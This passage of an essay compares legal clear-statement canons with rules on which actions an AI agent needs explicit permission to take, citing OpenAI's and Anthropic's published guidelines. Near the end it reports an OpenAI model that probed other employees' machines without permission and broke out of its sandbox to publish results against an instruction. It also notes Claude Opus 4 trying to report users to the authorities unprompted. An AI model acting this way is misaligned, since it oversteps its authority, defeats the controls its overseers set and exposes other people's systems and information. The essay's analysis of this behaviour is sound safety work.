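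The Court used that test in *Jones v. Hendrix* (2023), which concerned the same provision on second motions as *Bowe*. Jones argued that a later Supreme Court decision meant his conduct had not been a crime. The Court held that he could not bring this claim in a second challenge, and refused to require a clearer statement from Congress before barring it. Three years later, in *Bowe*, it did require one before giving up its own review of such cases. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities, so most of the justices did not change sides. The cases also differed because *Jones* concerned the claims a prisoner could bring, while *Bowe* concerned the Court's power to review a panel's ruling. But *Bowe* fits the *Jones* test poorly. The majority did not claim that the Constitution guaranteed this review, and Foster notes that the Court had no general power to hear federal criminal appeals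 until 1891.

In his opinion in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case decided a month after *Bowe*, Gorsuch accused some of his colleagues of a different inconsistency. He said Justice Kagan and other critics of the major questions doctrine had read broad words generously when agencies claimed power over workplace vaccination, evictions, power plants and student loans, but read similarly broad words narrowly when the president claimed power over tariffs. He thought their appeal to context so resembled the doctrine they had criticised that they "all but apply" it.

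*Bowe* supports a broader version of this charge, that critics of one clear-statement rule are willing to use others. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson all joined the majority in *Bowe*, although it never claimed that its reading of the statute was the best one. Gorsuch has a principled reason for treating the two rules differently, because he bases the major questions doctrine on the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. Kagan could reply with a point from a 2024 dissent that Foster quotes, in which she called presumptions like the one in *Boechler* "usually quite good guesses" about what Congress intends. A judge could reasonably guess that Congress seldom wants to end Supreme Court review through a cross-reference. But if the rule is only a guess about intent, the majority should have given more weight to the thirty years in which appeals courts read the law the other way.

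## Which AI agent actions could require explicit instruction

General words also cause trouble for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The quickest way to carry out a user's short instruction may be to delete something, spend money or change someone else's system. The agent's designers have to decide which actions the user must specifically mention before the agent can take them.

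The canons govern how courts read statutes, so they can only suggest where designers of AI agents might want a similar rule. An agent can usually ask the user what an unclear request means, whereas a court can't send a vague statute back to Congress and wait for an answer before deciding a case. Requiring explicit instruction may therefore take the user only a few seconds, while Congress would have to pass another law.

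### How models read general rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) applies legal interpretation to the written principles that developers use to train models. The study used 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five other models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

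The researchers also wrote twelve interpretive strategies for the models to follow. One resembled textualism, another purposivism, and ten came from narrower canons. For the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, giving every model the same strategy usually made their judgments more consistent. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but few helped with a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

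These results are decent evidence that developers should specify how a model is to read its rules. They don't show which reading is right, since five models can produce the same bad reading. When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite judgments, the judgments of all five models were on average closer to the broad one. But the experiment tested only rules like "do no harm", which restrict a model more when read broadly. It didn't test instructions like "tidy these files", where a broad reading gives the model more to do, so the results don't show that agents overstep their instructions.

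He and colleagues raise a case that bears more directly on an agent's authority. One principle in an early AI constitution favoured responses that were less risky for humanity in the long run, which a model could take as permission to act paternalistically. Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for serious wrongdoing, although the company had not explicitly told it to. The researchers concede that it is hard to show that vague principles cause such behaviour.

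### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, addresses that case directly. It forbids models from acting on their own initiative as enforcers of law or morality. It also contains two rules for agents, which OpenAI added in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its notice of the August 2026 revision mentions small, unspecified edits but no change to these rules.

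The first rule requires an agent to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The scope covers what the agent may try to do, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. Agreement can be implicit. If a programmer has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically, the agent may edit the code without asking again. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes the dates, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000 before it books anything. The agent must get approval before going beyond the scope, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's interest.

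Under the second rule, an agent should keep side effects to a minimum and prefer easily reversible steps. OpenAI's example is a user who asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved response, the agent offers to show the user a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. A clear-statement rule would not require this, because the user has already said "delete", and a court would apply a statute with equally plain words. The extra check is sensible if the agent might misjudge which emails are promotional, but its purpose is to prevent mistakes in carrying out an instruction that clearly authorises deletion.

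OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closest to a clear-statement rule in a short list of high-risk activities, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating further agents, which an agent may not do "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". OpenAI also gives its default instructions different strengths. Context can override a "guideline", so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted some swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and nothing a user or developer writes can override a root-level rule. In legal terms, the guideline resembles a rebuttable presumption, the user-level default a clear-statement rule, and the root-level rule a constitutional limit.

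*Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It tells Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the most plausible interpretation. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point out the second bug but not necessarily fix it. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

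The two companies' approaches would often lead to the same result. An agent that followed OpenAI's scope rule would also report the second bug before touching it. The approaches are more likely to differ when context strongly suggests permission for something on OpenAI's list. Suppose a user writes, "Do whatever you need to, but finish by six," and the agent could meet the deadline only by creating several more agents. OpenAI's rule requires explicit authorisation, which those words probably don't give. Under Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness, the deadline and the breadth of the permission would both count towards authorisation, as the tickets on the counter did in Barrett's babysitter example.

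Anthropic accepts that clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Permanent deletion and large payments seem to meet that description. But Anthropic also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, which counts against requiring explicit instruction for everything an agent does.

### Committing the user

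The rules on sovereign immunity and spending conditions suggest two of the best candidates for requiring explicit instruction, because both concern commitments that should be made by the party they bind.

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "sort out my refund", and the airline offers a voucher if she gives up all other claims against it. Accepting would sort out the refund in a sense, but she would lose the right to cash and perhaps to compensation for the delay. Just as Congress decides whether the public will pay for a new kind of lawsuit, she should decide whether to give up a claim. The main objection to the immunity rules is weaker here, because the airline loses almost nothing if the agent checks with her first. In *Nordic Village*, the strict reading left creditors without money they had a strong claim to.

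The analogy with immunity is too broad in one respect. People accept small liabilities whenever they buy something, and an agent that sought express permission for each would be useless for shopping. A workable rule would require the agent to ask only about liabilities above a set amount, or only before giving up rights on a specified list.

Spending conditions resemble the terms an agent accepts for its user. If a manager says "sign us up for the free trial", and the trial turns into a year's contract after 14 days, she is in something like Pennsylvania's position in *Pennhurst*, because she cannot knowingly agree to a term she has never seen. But *Pennhurst* protects a state from vague drafting, and the renewal clause may be perfectly clear to the agent, which has read it when the manager has not. The agent should therefore tell her the price and the renewal date and wait for her approval,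 even if the company wrote its terms clearly.

### Other people's systems and promises

An engineer asks an agent to speed up a company's website, and the agent traces the delay to a database that the payments team runs. Changing the database would resemble federal interference with a state's internal affairs. The engineer probably wasn't thinking of the database when making the request, and the payments team, which may have good reasons for its settings, has had no chance to object. This supports requiring an explicit instruction before the agent changes the database.

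The comparison with *Gregory* fails because the engineer lacks the power to give permission. *Gregory* required Congress to write clearly if it wanted to govern the retirement of state judges, but an engineer who has no authority over the payments database cannot acquire it by describing the change precisely. *Landor* is the better comparison, because even perfectly clear words could not replace the prison officers' consent. The agent needs permission from the payments team or from someone in charge of both teams.

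The presumption against extraterritoriality offers a weaker analogy for actions outside the place a user has named. Someone who writes "fix the failing tests in this folder" is thinking about the folder, so an agent should hesitate before editing files elsewhere. This caution rests on what the user probably intends, and context should be able to overcome it. If the tests cannot run until the agent downloads a standard piece of software, the user has in effect permitted the download.

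An action's location is also a poor guide to its risk. An edit inside the folder may change a live website used by thousands of customers. Looking up a manual on a server in another country harms nobody. In *Morrison*, the Court rejected a test based on effects because it was unpredictable. Agent designers have more reason than the Court did to use such a test, because the effects are what a user would want to know about.

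The canon on tribal treaties at least suggests the right question to ask about a user's promises to third parties. Under *Dion*, a court looks for evidence that Congress noticed the conflict with a treaty right and chose to end the right. If a user writes "clear my Thursday afternoon", and her calendar includes a call with a supplier that she has already postponed twice and promised to keep, an agent could likewise check whether she remembered the promise and decided to break it. The agent may find the promise in her email even if she has forgotten it.

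Many appointments are trivial to move, however, so comparing them to a treaty in which a tribe gave up most of its land overstates the stakes. The legal effect also differs. Courts apply a later statute that clearly ends a treaty right, but a user who explicitly tells an agent to abandon a signed contract has only shown that she chose to break it, and she still owes the other side whatever it requires.

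### Settled arrangements and doubtful legality

The presumption against retroactivity might seem to protect arrangements that people already rely on. If a manager tells an agent to give contractors read-only access to the company's documents, and several contractors are halfway through projects that require them to edit, the agent could reasonably ask whether she meant to include them.

*Landgraf* would not protect the contractors, though. Revoking their access starting tomorrow would upset their plans, but that alone does not make a rule retroactive. Undoing the edits they made last month would be closer to retroactivity in the legal sense. But the agent could probably restore those edits from a saved version, whereas interrupting a project might cause it to miss a deadline, which could not be undone. Irreversible harm is therefore a better trigger for requiring explicit instruction than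 retroactivity.

Constitutional avoidance suggests that when an agent has two plausible ways to carry out a request, it should choose the one that raises no serious legal doubt. If a user asks for contact details for staff at twenty companies, it makes sense for the agent to copy the directories those companies publish rather than gather private details in ways that may break privacy law.

An explicit instruction doesn't remove the legal doubt. When a statute is too clear for a court to avoid the constitutional question, the court has to address it, as *Jennings* required the lower court to do. Similarly, a user who expressly asks for the private details makes her wishes clear, but the legal question remains. One purpose of OpenAI's root-level rules, which users cannot override, is to avoid violations of law. But an agent that narrowed every request over a slight legal doubt would withhold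 a good deal of lawful help, much as courts applying modern avoidance have narrowed statutes that Congress was entitled to enact.

### Freeing up space in a cloud account

An employee tells an agent, "Free up space in our cloud account." The account holds caches (temporary copies that software can rebuild), backups going back three years, and a storage service that the analytics team set up. The agent could free space by removing any of them.

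The table compares two levels of required clarity. At the lower level, the agent can rely on the instruction and its context together, as under a rebuttable presumption. At the higher level, the employee must have named the kind of action, as under a clear-statement rule.

| Action | What the agent knows | Context can supply permission | The employee must name the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the caches | The software will rebuild them | Go ahead | Ask |
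| Delete backups more than a year old | A written company policy says to keep backups for 90 days | Go ahead | Ask |
| Cancel the analytics team's service | Nobody has opened its files for four months | Ask | Ask |

The higher level is too strict for the caches. Almost anyone who asks for more space would expect the agent to clear them, so checking with the employee first would waste their time.

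The backups are a harder case. The policy is good evidence that nobody needs them, and a court applying a presumption would probably accept such evidence. But the policy may be out of date, or someone may have kept the old backups for a lawsuit or an audit.

The agent's ability to ask changes the error-cost formula, because it no longer has to risk one mistake or the other. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the employee's time. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the agent to go ahead, and *A* the harm, in minutes of work, if it goes ahead when she doesn't want it to. Going ahead has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A* minutes, so the agent should ask when that exceeds two.

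If the agent is 95% sure it may clear the caches, and clearing them wrongly would mean ten minutes of slow loading, the expected loss is half a minute and it should go ahead. If it is equally sure it may delete the backups, but losing them would destroy 40 hours of work, the expected loss is two hours. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure before deleting them without asking made sense. A fairly strict rule is therefore easy to justify for permanent deletion, even when the context strongly suggests permission. The same strictness has greater drawbacks in court, because a judge can't settle the doubt by asking the legislature a quick question.

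OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. A question that the employee answers without reading takes two minutes and doesn't prevent a mistake. The agent can ask fewer questions by clearing the caches first and then sending one message with the age and size of the backups, the space it would gain and the policy it found.

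She may also be asleep or travelling. An agent working overnight is then in a position somewhat closer to a court's, but it still has options that a court lacks. It could copy the old backups to cheaper storage, check that the copies work, and leave permanent deletion until morning. If the account is about to run out of space and take down the company's website, waiting is harmful too, and the agent may have to take the least damaging step available.

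The analytics service is different because the employee may not be the right person to ask. The team might need its files only for an annual report, so four months without use is weak evidence that they are no longer needed. Even a clear instruction from her, such as "cancel the analytics team's service", would not show that she has the authority to cancel it. The agent should check who controls the service and, if she does not, contact the team. If it can't, it can tell her how much space the service uses and let her raise the matter.

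### One inferred permission and one broken instruction

Some of the behaviour that worries developers comes from an agent treating its task as wider than it is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. After the model took several unwanted actions, OpenAI paused access to it and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of its work and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier tasks, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be minor.

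In one of the missed cases, the model found that a computing resource it expected was gone. It began exploring other running machines that belonged to the person it was working for, and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI thought it had no good reason to do so. The model may have inferred that its job included looking for the missing resource. That inference is at least arguable for the machines of the person it was working for, though the model should still have done only what the task needed. For the other employees' machines, the answer would have been clear under a rule requiring express permission from whoever controls a system.

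A clarity rule would not have prevented the most striking incident in OpenAI's account. The model found a significant improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI had confined the model to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its results on GitHub.

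OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this could not make the method secret again. Other participants had already seen the submission, and several later records in the contest cited it.

The word "only" had already ruled out GitHub. But the contest's instructions were explicit too, so an agent that merely looked for explicit permission would have found some. A clarity rule therefore has to specify whose words count, just as courts applying a strict clear-statement rule count the enacted text and not a committee report. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks sources of instructions by authority, and material that a model reads through its tools normally has no authority of its own. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a clarification that such material may sometimes have implicit authority, if following it matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A public post that the user had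 excluded would fail both conditions.

The sandbox makes the case clearer still, because the model had to get past a barrier as well as disregard an instruction. The meaning of that instruction was not in serious doubt, and the model needed to obey it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds. In addition to the monitor, OpenAI gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. Longer or more careful wording would have added little, since the model could have forgotten or overridden that too.
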